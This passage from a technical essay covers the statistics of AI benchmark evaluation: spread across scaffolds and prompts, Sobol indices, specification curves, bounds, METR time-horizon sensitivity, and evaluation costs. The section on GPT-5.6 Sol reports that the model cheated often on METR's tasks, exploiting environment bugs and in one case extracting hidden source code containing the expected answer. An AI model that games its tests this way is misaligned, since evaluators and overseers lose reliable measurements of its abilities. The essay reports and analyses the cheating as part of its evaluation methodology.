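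| Source of the spread | Standard deviation between scaffolds | Interval for B |
|---|---|---|
| Gringras: short safety questions | 5 points | 48% to 72% |
| Starace: GAIA, harder level | 8 points | 43% to 77% |
| *Agent Evaluation Reliability*: nine agent benchmarks | 15 points | 32% to 83% |

All three standard deviations are rough conversions from the published results. The first is a typical standard deviation of one model's scores over the four configurations. The second is the average of Starace's gaps, 13 points with the affected runs included, divided by 1.7, because three draws from a normal distribution span about 1.7 standard deviations on average. The third combines the scaffold's own effect with its interactions with model and benchmark, and assumes that the 200 tasks vary in difficulty as much as HAL's do. It is the least certain, ranging from 3 points if all four components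 are at the bottom of their 95% intervals to 29 if all are at the top.

The choice among them depends mainly on the tasks. If the 200 tasks are short questions that any reasonable scaffold would pass to the model intact, even 5 points may be too high, because map-reduce accounts for most of that spread. If the tasks involve many steps with tools, 8 points is more plausible than 5, and the evaluator can't rule out 15. The scaffolds in the earlier study should also resemble those in the population she has in mind. The spread between a general-purpose scaffold and a specialist one is weak evidence of how much two versions of the same specialist scaffold would differ.

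She also has to assume that the new model is exchangeable with the earlier ones. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* gives some support for this across the whole population. It removed each of the 54 models in turn and found that the estimated variance components hardly changed, so no single model was responsible for them. But it also points out that a stable spread across a population doesn't show how an unseen model will behave. A new frontier model may be more capable than all the earlier ones, or its developer may have trained it to work with a particular scaffold.

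Even exchangeable models can differ widely in how much their scores vary across configurations. In Gringras's data, the standard deviation over the four configurations ranged from 1.3 points for Gemini to 7.8 for DeepSeek. The half-width of the evaluator's interval would be 7 points with Gemini's standard deviation and 17 with DeepSeek's. She could average over this range as well, but the result would still describe a model picked at random from the population.

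It is tempting to borrow more than the spread. If other models lose 7 points under map-reduce, the evaluator might subtract 7 from her own model's score to predict what a map-reduce user would get. The interaction between model and scaffold limits how well this works. Suppose *k* earlier models changed by an average of *m* points, with a standard deviation of *s* between models. If the changes are normally distributed, a 95% prediction interval for the change in a new model is

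*m* ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*k*),

where *t* is 2.57 for six models. For ReAct, Gringras's six models give an interval from −6 to +5 points. Borrowing works tolerably well there, because all the models reacted weakly. For map-reduce, *m* is −7 and *s* is 7.2, so the interval runs from −27 to +13, and the evaluator can't even be confident that her model's score would fall.

Testing more of the other models would help only up to a point. With a very large number of them, the evaluator would know *m* and *s* almost exactly, but if *s* stayed at 7.2 points, the prediction would still be uncertain by 14 points in either direction. That uncertainty is about how the scaffold affects the new model in particular, so to reduce it she has to run the new model with the scaffold.

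## Testing how far a conclusion depends on the conditions

Every interval for B so far has needed a probability distribution, either weights for the prompts or a spread between scaffolds taken from other models. Sensitivity analysis usually doesn't need one. The evaluator recomputes the result under different conditions or assumptions and reports how much it changes, giving a range or a map of which choices lead to which results instead of a single interval.

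The two approaches can be combined, as they were in the table of intervals for B. Each row used one spread between prompts (0, 2, 4 or 8 points) and averaged over the prompt effect. Comparing the rows was a sensitivity analysis.

Messing suggests averaging over prompt wordings that could stand in for one another, because they are a sample of the possible wordings. He recommends reporting, alongside the main estimate, how much the result depends on the temperature, the judge and the scoring method, because the evaluator chooses these deliberately. He counts scaffolds as prompt variants, which is hard to accept because people choose scaffolds at least as deliberately as they choose judges.

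### Changing one condition at a time

The simplest sensitivity analysis starts from the configuration that the evaluator used. She changes the prompt and reruns the tasks, then restores the old prompt and changes the scaffold. Suppose the true scores are these:

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 60% | 61% |
| New prompt | 61% | 75% |

Each change alone adds one point, so she would expect about 62% from both together and report that the score hardly depends on either. But with both changes, the model scores 75%. This could happen if, for example, the new prompt tells the model to test its code before answering, but only the new scaffold has a tool for running code. The interaction is 75 − 61 − 61 + 60, or 13 points, and she would miss it if she changed only one condition at a time, because she would never test both changes together.

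Changing one condition at a time leaves a larger share of combinations untested as the number of conditions grows. With ten conditions that have two settings each, the method tests only the starting point and the ten combinations that differ from it in one setting, which is 11 of 1,024. A large change in the score shows that it depends on the condition that was changed, but a small change is weak evidence that it doesn't.

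Running the fourth combination may not settle the matter either, because the interaction combines the noise in four scores. If each score came from a different set of 200 tasks, the standard error of the interaction would be 6.7 points, and even an interaction of 13 points would fall just short of statistical significance. If all four combinations used the same 200 tasks, differences in task difficulty would cancel out, and the standard error would be about 4 points under the split of variance assumed earlier for dividing 1,000 calls.

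### Sobol indices

When the evaluator has run combinations of conditions, she can ask how much of the variation in scores each condition accounts for. Sobol (1993), in *Sensitivity Estimates for Nonlinear Mathematical Models*, divided the variance of a model's output among its inputs and their interactions. Let *Y* be the score and *cⱼ* one of the conditions, and suppose the conditions vary independently of each other. The first-order index of *cⱼ* is

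*Fⱼ* = Var(E[*Y* | *cⱼ*]) / Var(*Y*).

The numerator is the variance of the average scores for each setting of *cⱼ*. The index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the evaluator fixed this condition. The total index is

*Tⱼ* = E[Var(*Y* | all conditions except *cⱼ*)] / Var(*Y*),

the share that would remain, on average, if she fixed every other condition and let only this one vary. It includes all the interactions that involve *cⱼ*, so a gap between the two indices is a sign of interactions.

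In the two-by-two example with equal weights, the scores have a variance of 38.7. The old prompt averages 60.5% and the new one 68%, a variance of 14.1 between them, so the first-order index of the prompt is 0.36. The variance between prompts is 0.25 with the old scaffold and 49 with the new one. These two variances average 24.6, so the total index of the prompt is 0.64. The scaffold has the same first-order and total indices. Together, the two first-order indices account for 73% of the variance, and the interaction between prompt and scaffold accounts for the other 27%.

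Many sensitivity measures describe how fast the result changes as an input increases. That makes sense for a token budget but not for prompts, which have no order. Sobol indices use only the scores and the weight of each setting, so they work for an unordered list. They don't show which prompt is better, and they describe only the prompts on the list. If every prompt instructs the model to reason step by step, a low index doesn't show how much the score would change with prompts that don't.

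Sensitivity analysis generally needs no probability distribution, but Sobol indices do because they use weights. If only one user in ten has the new prompt and, independently, one in ten has the new scaffold, the interaction's share of the variance rises from 27% to 59%, while the total variance falls from 38.7 to 2.3 because few users have both. An index is a proportion of the total variance, so the evaluator should always report that variance as well.

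Noise is another reason to do so. If all four configurations had the same true score, equal and independent noise would on average produce first-order indices of 0.33 and total indices of 0.67, almost the same as in the example, where the conditions really matter. The evaluator has to estimate the noise and subtract it before she interprets the indices. If she has already fitted a model with variance components, she can calculate the indices from those, leaving out the component for noise. Estimating total indices takes many more runs than changing one condition at a time.

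Indices summarise the variance of scores but don't show the shape of their distribution. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, describe a sensitivity analysis that estimates the whole distribution of scores over prompts from a few runs. They assume that each prompt has its own success rate, drawn from a mixture of one to four Beta distributions, and fit the mixture to the number of successes with each prompt.

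They tested the method on the complete results that Polo and colleagues had collected. With 300 marks from MMLU, the estimated distribution was off by 3.7 points on average, compared with 8.5 for a similar method that also uses only the marks. The version of PromptEval that uses the text of the templates did better on MMLU when it had more marks. An error of 3.7 points is larger than the spread of roughly 2 points that Polo's results imply within a subject, so 300 marks are too few to measure it.

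### Specification curves

The evaluator also makes scoring choices after the test. Suppose that 8 of the 200 answers in the running example were correct but in the wrong format, and 6 others were cut off by the output limit. Under strict rules the score is 120 out of 200, or 60%. Accepting the 8 misformatted answers raises it to 64%. Leaving out the 6 incomplete answers instead gives 120 out of 194, or 62%, and doing both gives 66%. None of these rules is unreasonable, and the evaluator can compare them without new runs.

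*Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2016) proposes listing all the reasonable choices, combining them in every way, and reporting the result of each combination. *Specification Curve Analysis* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2020) calls each combination a specification. Its method sorts the estimates from lowest to highest and plots them as a curve, with marks underneath to show which choices produced each one. A reader can then see, for instance, that all the high estimates come from one scoring rule. The method also tests whether a curve like the observed one would be likely if there were no effect.

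Both methods come from research on people, where a flexible analysis can produce almost any finding. Language models make this easier. Messing cites 2025 work by Baumann and colleagues on studies that use language models to label data. With state-of-the-art models, some choices of model and prompt led to a wrong conclusion for 31% of the hypotheses they tested. Someone who chose the model and prompt in bad faith could have reversed the sign of 68% of the statistically significant effects.

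Gringras planned two specification curves for his study of scaffolds and listed 29 choices a researcher could have made differently. The main curve varies three of them: which benchmarks to include, which models to include, and what to do with answers the software could not read. Together they give 18 specifications. A broader, exploratory curve varies nine choices and gives 384.

Safety scores fell under map-reduce in all 18 analyses, which is good evidence that no single model or benchmark produced the fall. But the analyses largely share the same runs, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 18 separate experiments would be. They also leave 26 of the 29 choices unchanged. If each of the 29 choices had only two options, there would be 537 million specifications.

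A curve can be flat and still omit the choice that matters most. Gringras's main curve did not vary the method for identifying refusals, which had large effects elsewhere in the study. He used a language model to judge whether a response was a refusal. Searching the responses for keywords instead would have created, reversed or overstated four of his five exploratory findings.

### Bounds and tipping points

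Specification curves cover only conditions that someone varied. For conditions that nobody varied, the evaluator can ask what results would be possible. The economist Charles Manski has developed this approach, called partial identification, since the late 1980s. It starts with what the data imply without further assumptions, then adds assumptions one at a time.

Suppose half of a company's users have the prompt that the evaluator tested, on which the model scores 60%, and the other half have an untested prompt. Ignoring sampling error, the average score across all users is between 30%, if the model always fails with the untested prompt, and 80%, if it always succeeds. Running more tasks with the tested prompt would not narrow this range. If *w* is the share of users with the tested prompt, the bounds are 60*w* and 60*w* + 100(1 − *w*) percent. The evaluator can then safely claim that the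 model solves more than half of its users' tasks only if *w* is above 83%, or above 94% if she uses the lower end of the 95% confidence interval instead of 60%.

Few people believe that a different prompt could reduce the model's score to zero. If the evaluator assumes that a different prompt changes the score by at most 10 points, the bounds narrow to 55% and 65%. Stronger assumptions give more precise conclusions, but fewer people will believe them. Manski (2003) calls this trade-off the law of decreasing credibility in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*. If the evaluator reports bounds under several assumptions, from weakest to strongest, readers can use the narrowest bounds whose assumptions they accept.

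A tipping point analysis measures how wrong an assumption would have to be to change the conclusion. Statisticians use it for clinical trials when patients drop out, to find out how badly the missing patients would have had to do for the drug's benefit to disappear.

In the running example, take the claim that B, the average over a population of prompts, is above 50%. With a spread of *τ* between prompts, the lower end of the 95% interval is 60% minus 1.96 × √(0.0012 + *τ*²). It stays above 50% only if

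*τ* < √((0.10/1.96)² − 0.0012) ≈ 0.037,

or about 3.7 points. An evaluator who has no idea what *τ* is can report this number, and a reader can compare it with what other studies found. For short answers and a grader that accepts every correct form, the evidence suggested a spread of 1 or 2 points, so the claim survives. With the 4 points implied by the thermodynamics prompts it just fails. The spreads borrowed for scaffolds, from 5 to 15 points, are all too large, so the claim doesn't extend to a population of scaffolds.

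More tasks would raise the tipping point, but never above 5.1 points. The tipping point also depends on how much certainty the reader wants. A reader who wants only 95% confidence that B is above 50%, and doesn't need an upper limit, can tolerate a spread of 5.0 points with the original 200 tasks.

### The time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6

METR examined the sensitivity of its own results in 2026. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a human would need for tasks at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) warned that the time horizon isn't how long a model can work independently, and that many readers overstate its precision.

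The calculation fits a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *β* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, the estimate of *h* was 12 hours. METR's 95% interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) reported in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. The interval comes from a hierarchical bootstrap over families of tasks, single tasks and attempts, so it covers the choice of tasks but takes the shape of the curve and the task lengths as given.

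In March, METR (2026) varied factors that the interval does not account for, just after correcting a mistake in the fitting that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to a quarter. The table shows some of the results for Opus 4.6, the model closest to the limits of the test.

| Analysis | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard | 12 h |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as solved | 9 h |
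| Same steepness for all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Correcting for noise in the task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Noise correction and same steepness | 7 h 51 min |
| Noise correction and private tasks only | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, better results on easy tasks lower the estimate. The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten it. A flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Because no task was longer than 30 hours, there were few results on long tasks to limit this effect.

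The noise comes from the human times. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of four. The lengths of the longest tasks are mostly guesses. In the version of the suite released in January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. When a task looks very long, its length is more likely to be overestimated than underestimated, which raises the horizon of a model that solves it.

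To correct for this, METR added more noise to the task lengths, measured how much the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to no noise. The method is rough, because adding about as much noise as the data already contain increased the horizon by anywhere from 0% to 150%.

Changing one choice at a time would have been misleading for these data. Using the same steepness for all models cuts the horizon by about 30%, and the noise correction cuts it by 36%. If the two effects multiplied, applying both would reduce the horizon to 5 hours and 20 minutes. The actual result is 7 hours and 51 minutes, because the two changes largely correct the same distortion.

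METR concludes that reasonable choices generally give estimates within the confidence interval and that the selection of tasks is the larger source of uncertainty. Both points are fair, but the interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, so very different estimates can still fall inside it. The alternatives in the table all lie below the standard estimate, which is a reason to lower the estimate as well as to widen the interval.

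How much the shift matters depends on the conclusion. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that horizons on the original plot doubled every four months. At that rate, a 36% cut equals less than three months of progress, so the claim that horizons are growing fast still holds. But the claim that growth sped up in early 2026 is no longer supported. Lee notes that the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice the estimate for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, and that nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration is real.

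### Three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the same suite. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold.

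| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. The standard row alone would have looked like an ordinary result, with a narrower interval than the one for Opus 4.6. A reader could not have inferred the other two rows from that interval.

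If the question is what the model can do without cheating, the top and bottom rows are close to Manski's bounds. An attempt in which the model cheated doesn't show whether it could have solved the task honestly. Counting all these attempts as failures assumes that it never could, and counting them as successes assumes that it always could. The rows are not strict bounds, because METR may have missed some cheating, and any attempts it missed count as successes in every row.

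Leaving out the attempts in which the model cheated assumes that, without cheating, it would have done as well on them as on its other attempts at tasks of the same length. That is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. Excluding these attempts also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI research. That conclusion may well be right, but METR based it on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, not on the time-horizon test.

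METR also believes that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. If so, how much the treatment of cheating matters depends on the prompt, and an evaluator could learn something by rerunning the tasks with clearer instructions. Repairing the bugs that the model exploited would help more directly. Longer tasks would help establish the shape of the curve, and METR added some in November, Newsroom America reports, but an attempt at a longer task is just as ambiguous if the model cheats on it. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also has a section of robustness checks.

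### Who decides what goes on the list

Critics of sensitivity analysis can object that the range of results depends on which specifications the analyst lists. An analyst can make a result look fragile by adding an odd scoring rule, or solid by leaving out specifications that would change it.

The objection is strongest against counting how many specifications agree. In the two-by-two example, three of the four configurations score about 60%. If the evaluator added ten paraphrases of the old prompt, all with the old scaffold, 13 of 14 would score about 60%, but she would have learned almost nothing about the conditions that matter. "All 18 specifications agree" is therefore not a probability. The range is less sensitive to such additions and would still run from 60% to 75%, but a single bad specification can widen it greatly.

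Simonsohn and colleagues try to limit this freedom by admitting only specifications that are sensible tests of the question, statistically valid and not redundant. Gringras registered his study before collecting the data, which makes it harder to choose the list to suit the result. Even with these steps, the list may omit a choice that affects the conclusion.

Data can sometimes help in choosing between specifications. METR fitted each curve without one family of tasks, predicted the results for that family, and repeated this for every family. The version with the same steepness for all models predicted better than the others, including the standard one. This is a reason to give its lower horizon more weight than if it were just one of several alternatives. This kind of check can't settle how to count cheating, because the three rules measure different things about the same behaviour.

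Averaging doesn't avoid the problem either, because its result depends on the choice of *Q*.

### Deciding with wide bounds

A different objection is that wide bounds are useless even if they represent the uncertainty accurately. A company has to either adopt the model or not, and "between 30% and 80%" doesn't seem to help it decide.

Wide bounds are sometimes enough for a decision. With bounds of 30% and 80%, the model meets the company's needs if the required success rate is 25% and falls short if it is 85%. If the required rate is between the bounds, the company can't decide from the data without a further assumption. A narrower interval would have included that assumption, possibly without the reader's knowledge.

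The company can also use minimax regret, a decision rule studied by Manski that doesn't require probabilities. It picks the option whose worst possible mistake is smallest. Suppose the company gains one unit for every point by which the success rate exceeds 50% and loses one for every point below. If it adopts the model and the rate turns out to be 30%, it loses 20 units it could have kept. If it declines and the rate would have been 80%, it misses out on 30. Under this rule the company would therefore adopt the model. If it lost two units for every point below 50%, the worst mistake from adopting would be 40 units, and it would decline.

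This only partly answers the complaint. The rule uses only the two extremes, so whoever sets the bounds strongly influences the decision, and a far-fetched worst case counts as much as a likely one. A company willing to say that 30% is very unlikely would do better to use that information by going back to a probability distribution.

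## What averaging and sensitivity analysis cost

An evaluator can test other prompts and scaffolds instead of making assumptions about them, but each condition she varies multiplies the cost. Trying each of the 200 tasks three times with every combination of five prompts and three scaffolds would take 9,000 attempts instead of 200. At $4 per attempt, she would pay $36,000 instead of $800.

Adding judges increases only the grading cost, because several judges can grade the same saved answer. The judge is therefore usually the cheapest condition to vary, though not always. Running OpenAI's o1 on PaperBench, where agents replicate 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $8,000, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Grading adds $1,320 with the smaller o3-mini as the judge, but would add about $16,600 with o1, twice the cost of the runs.

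### What one evaluation costs

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) report spending about $40,000 on 21,730 runs with nine models and nine benchmarks, or $1.84 per run. This paid for at most two scaffolds per benchmark and one attempt at each task. Hugging Face calculates that eight attempts at each task would have cost about $320,000. Even with one attempt, the researchers left out Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost $20,000. They also had to discard one scaffold's results after paying for them, because its prompts contained examples from the benchmark.

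*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) collected the prices of 242 HAL evaluations, each covering a whole benchmark with one model and one scaffold.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Median price | Highest price | Median price per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | $163 | $1,600 | $3.26 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | $276 | $1,610 | $0.92 |
| GAIA | 165 | $140 | $2,829 | $0.85 |
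| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | $66 | $510 | $1.47 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | $22 | $180 | $0.44 |

The highest price in the table is mostly due to the scaffold. HAL's page *o3 Medium (April 2025)* lists $2,828.54 for OpenAI's o3 on GAIA with a general-purpose scaffold, and $136.39 for the same model with a scaffold made for web research. The more expensive run also solved fewer tasks, 28% compared with 33%. An evaluator who wants to vary the scaffold can't estimate the total by multiplying the first scaffold's price by the number of scaffolds. The $2,828.54 run is an extreme case, though. HAL's leaderboard *GAIA Benchmark* does not list it, and the most expensive entry there cost $1,686.

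A full Sobol analysis, which divides the variance in scores among the conditions, costs much more. The usual design starts with two independent lists of random configurations. For each condition, the evaluator makes another list by copying the first and replacing that condition's settings with those from the second. Comparing the new list's scores with the first list's, where only that condition differs, gives the condition's total index. Comparing them with the second list's, where only that condition is the same, gives its first-order index. With five conditions and 500 configurations per list, the analysis takes 500 × (5 + 2), or 3,500, full evaluations. At $2,828.54 each, they cost about $9.9 million.

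That is about 2% of what Epoch AI estimates xAI spent on training Grok 4, so a large developer could afford it, but few outside evaluators could. Even at $136.39 per evaluation, the analysis would cost about $477,000.

Few evaluators need this design, though. Lists of 500 make sense for computer simulations that are cheap to run and have inputs that can take any value. If each of the five conditions has only three settings, there are 243 configurations. Running each of them once would cost about $33,000 at the lower price and cover every combination, but the evaluator would still know nothing about settings that were not on her list.

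### How many runs to give each scaffold

With a fixed budget, the evaluator has to choose between more scaffolds and more runs with each. Suppose that setting up a scaffold costs *a* dollars and a run costs *r* dollars. She tests *K* scaffolds with *n* runs each, all on different tasks. If the scaffolds are random draws from the population she cares about, the variance of the average score around B is

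σ²(scaffold)/*K* + σ²(run)/(*Kn*),

and the cost is *K*(*a* + *rn*). A budget of *D* dollars therefore buys *D*/(*a* + *rn*) scaffolds. Substituting this for *K* and multiplying out gives

variance × *D* = *a*σ²(scaffold) + *r*σ²(run) + *rn*σ²(scaffold) + *a*σ²(run)/*n*.

The first two terms don't depend on *n*. The third grows with *n* and the fourth shrinks, and because their product is constant, their sum is smallest when they are equal. The best number of runs per scaffold is therefore

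*n* = √[(*a*/*r*) × σ²(run)/σ²(scaffold)].

If a scaffold costs $600 to set up and each run costs $4, the setup cost is 150 times the run cost. If the variance is 0.24 between runs and 0.0016 between scaffolds, that ratio is also 150, so each scaffold should get 150 runs. Each scaffold then costs $1,200 in total, and a $6,000 budget covers five scaffolds.

| Scaffolds for $6,000 | Runs with each | Standard error |
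|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,350 | 4.2 points |
| 2 | 600 | 3.2 points |
| 5 | 150 | 2.5 points |
| 8 | 37 | 3.2 points |

The best number of runs per scaffold does not depend on the budget, so an evaluator with twice the money should test twice as many scaffolds, still with 150 runs each. Rough estimates of the variances are enough, because on the original budget, testing four or six scaffolds would give an error of 2.6 points, almost the same as testing five.

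The assumed spread of 4 points between scaffolds is on the low side. In one estimate, Messing put the interaction between model and scaffold alone at 3.5 points, after reanalysing results from 17 models with six scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. If the spread is instead the 8 points derived from GAIA, the evaluator should give each scaffold about 75 runs. Six scaffolds with 100 runs each would then have an error of 3.8 points, compared with 8.1 for one scaffold.

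The example also needs 750 different tasks. If the benchmark has only 200, the five scaffolds have to share them, and the error for new tasks is about 3.5 points. With one scaffold, the error would be at least 5.0 points, because repeated attempts at the same tasks do little to reduce it.

The weakest assumption is the $600 set-up cost per scaffold. If a scaffold took two weeks to build and tune, at $5,000 a week, the formula would give 612 runs per scaffold, and five scaffolds would cost about $62,000. Shared software can lower set-up costs. Kapoor and colleagues say theirs reduced the work of adding a benchmark from weeks to hours. If set-up cost only $60 per scaffold, $6,000 would buy 24 scaffolds with 47 runs each, and the error would be 1.7 points. The evaluator might have trouble finding 24 scaffolds, although the Terminal-Bench leaderboard had 23 when Ndzomga collected its results.

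Each new prompt needs almost no set-up, so the formula gives less than one run per prompt. In practice, this means using a new prompt for every task, which was also the best way to divide 1,000 calls.

### Paying for judges and repeats

Messing used the variance formula from his safety application to project the error and price of 360 possible designs. In the baseline design, one judge grades each of 141 responses once, using one set of instructions. Using three judges and three sets of instructions costs nine times as much and reduces the standard error by 49%. The full design, with three judges, five sets of instructions and eight repeats, costs 120 times as much as the baseline but reduces the error by only another 5%.

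Both designs use the same 141 responses and the same three judges, so the larger one can't reduce the uncertainty from either. Most of its extra cost comes from repeats, which average out noise that was already a negligible part of the error. Without spending more than the original price, an evaluator could cut the error by 9% by grading fewer responses with more judges.

These are projections from estimated variances, and the prices cover only grading, since the responses already existed. A ninefold increase adds little to the bill for a few hundred short judgments but a lot to the bill for an agent evaluation. The result is therefore a good reason to add judges but offers little guidance on whether to add scaffolds.

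Repeating questions also helped little on MMLU. Messing compared two plans that used the same number of calls. The plan that asked every question three times had an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as the plan that allocated calls as his design study recommended.

Evaluators who publish their transcripts, as HAL does, let others add judges, though not prompts or scaffolds, for the price of the grading.

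### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

An evaluator usually fixes the number of runs before she knows how much the results will vary. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents optstop, a free tool from the UK's AI Security Institute for deciding when to stop while the evaluation is running. Its rules apply to repeated attempts at a single task and to groups of tasks, such as all the tasks in one benchmark with one model.

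The first rule stops sampling when the credible interval is narrow enough, which by default means a 97% interval less than 5 points wide. The second stops sampling when the interval has nearly stopped shrinking over recent updates. If neither applies, the evaluation runs to its planned end. The tasks have to come in random order, because if the easy ones came first, the estimate could look precise while it was still too high.

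Rare successes require more caution. If a model has failed every attempt so far, its estimated success rate is near zero and the interval is narrow, even though the model might succeed soon. When the estimated rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before applying the first rule, so the interval has to be less than 1 point wide. It also makes the second rule five times stricter.

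In a simplified calculation with a flat prior and independent attempts, the evaluator could stop after 68 failures in a row without the guard, but would need 348 with it. If the model succeeds on 1% of attempts, the guard cuts her chance of missing the ability from 50% to 3%. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, her chance of missing the ability is still about 70% with the guard.

Pilditch tested optstop with three kinds of scoring (right or wrong, ordered categories, and continuous scores) at three levels of performance. Each of the nine settings had about 200 tasks with ten attempts each. He ran all the attempts, recorded where optstop would have stopped, and compared the score at that point with the score from all the attempts. Stopping early would have avoided between 57% and 97% of the attempts. The two scores differed by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 points at most.

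The savings depend on the original plan. Ten attempts per task is a lot, and AISI's *Optimal stopping* acknowledges that leaner designs may save less. In the running example, with one attempt at each of 200 tasks, the 97% interval for new tasks is about 15 points wide, so the first rule would save nothing if it used that interval. Ben, who wants to know about new tasks, would need about 1,800 tasks to narrow it to 5 points. For right-or-wrong scores, optstop instead calculates the average success rate over the tasks in the group, as Ana does. The interval for that average can become narrow with far fewer tasks, but it leaves out the uncertainty about which tasks the benchmark happens to contain.

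The interval can also be too narrow. In simulations of right-or-wrong scoring, intervals meant to contain the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. The lowest success rate in the nine settings was about 5%, so the guard for rare successes never took effect, and Pilditch tested it separately. Before relying on the tool, evaluators can test it on their own data by applying it to a finished evaluation or by having it record its decisions without acting on them.

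The tool doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from using the same prompt, scaffold or judge throughout. The close match between the full and shortened scores doesn't measure this uncertainty, because both came from the same conditions. The best use of the saved runs may be to test other conditions. In the right-or-wrong settings, optstop saved at least 59% of about 2,000 runs, enough for more than a thousand runs with new prompts.

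### Running fewer tasks

Other methods save money by running only part of the benchmark and predicting the full score. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) describes two steps these methods share. The evaluator first uses earlier models' results to choose a small set of informative tasks, then uses the same results to learn how scores on that set relate to scores on the whole benchmark.

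The Anchor Points method groups tasks that the same models tend to solve, runs one typical task from each group, and weights the result by the group's size. tinyBenchmarks estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability, then fills in the missing results with predicted probabilities. Bowyer and colleagues choose tasks that are closely related to the overall score but not to each other, and fit a regression that also takes pairs of tasks into account. With results from 30 earlier models and 5% of the tasks, their method generally predicted scores better than the older methods.

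The savings can be large for question-and-answer benchmarks. According to Hugging Face, tinyBenchmarks estimated scores on the 14,000 questions of MMLU from 100 questions, with an error of about 2%. By comparison, the average of 100 randomly chosen questions would have a standard error of nearly 5 points at an accuracy of 60%. For agent benchmarks, which are smaller and have more varied tasks, the largest reduction that preserved rankings was 2- to 3.5-fold.

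That reduction comes from Ndzomga, who keeps only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. A task that nearly all agents solve, or nearly all fail, does little to show which agent is better. The filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. It doesn't suit every benchmark, since SciCode had only four tasks in the range.

The filter preserves rankings much better than scores. When Ndzomga predicted results for a scaffold missing from the earlier data, the best method still ordered about 90% of agent pairs correctly. But its predictions explained only 65% of the variation in scores, compared with 90% when just one agent was missing. On Online Mind2Web, the predictions for a new scaffold were worse than giving every agent the average score. A reader who wants to know whether 60% is the right figure, rather than which of two agents is better, should therefore be wary of this saving.

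A prediction of the full score also can't be more informative than the full score. If the full benchmark would give Ben an interval from 53% to 67%, a perfect prediction would give him the same interval. The uncertainty from using a single prompt remains.

### Running fewer attempts

Some claims are about repeated success, such as whether an agent would complete a task 60 times in a row. Checking this directly takes at least 60 attempts at each task. Tironi and colleagues estimate it from five or ten attempts, using the method they applied to prompts.

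Estimating a model's reliability directly from a few attempts is misleading. A model with a 95% chance of solving a task has a 77% chance of succeeding five times out of five. The evaluator might conclude that it never fails, although its chance of 60 successes in a row is only 5%. One method instead estimates how success rates are distributed across all the tasks and uses that distribution to calculate the chance of a long streak. With ten attempts per task, it reduced the average error in the estimated chance of 60 successes in a row from 12.0 points to 4.9.

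They recommend the direct calculation once there are as many attempts as the claim requires. Their method also doesn't remove the uncertainty about the tasks. On a mathematics competition with 30 problems and five attempts at each, the 95% intervals were 25 to 30 points wide. The method assumes that attempts at the same task are independent, so it may underestimate the chance of a long streak if failures tend to cluster.

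### Borrowing results from other models

Trying out conditions costs much less on an inexpensive model. In HAL's GAIA results, the cheapest evaluation, with DeepSeek V3, cost $5, and the most expensive, with Claude Opus 4, cost $1,686. An evaluator could use the cheap model to find faulty tasks, debug scaffolds and get a first estimate of the variances for the allocation formula.

An evaluator can't use tests on another model to find out which scaffold suits the expensive one. Kapoor and colleagues found that on Online Mind2Web, Claude models did better with one scaffold and OpenAI models with the other. This interaction between model and scaffold is the part of the uncertainty that tests on another model don't reduce, and it also limits how much extra tasks can improve a ranking.

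Predicting the expensive model's score from a subset of tasks is even riskier if the model is stronger than those the method learned from. Suppose every earlier model failed the same 60 of the 200 tasks. Their results can't show which of the 60 a better model would solve first, or whether its successes on other tasks predict success on these. A method might therefore drop all 60 and predict that the new model fails them too. If the new model can solve 30 of them, the predicted score is 15 percentage points too low.

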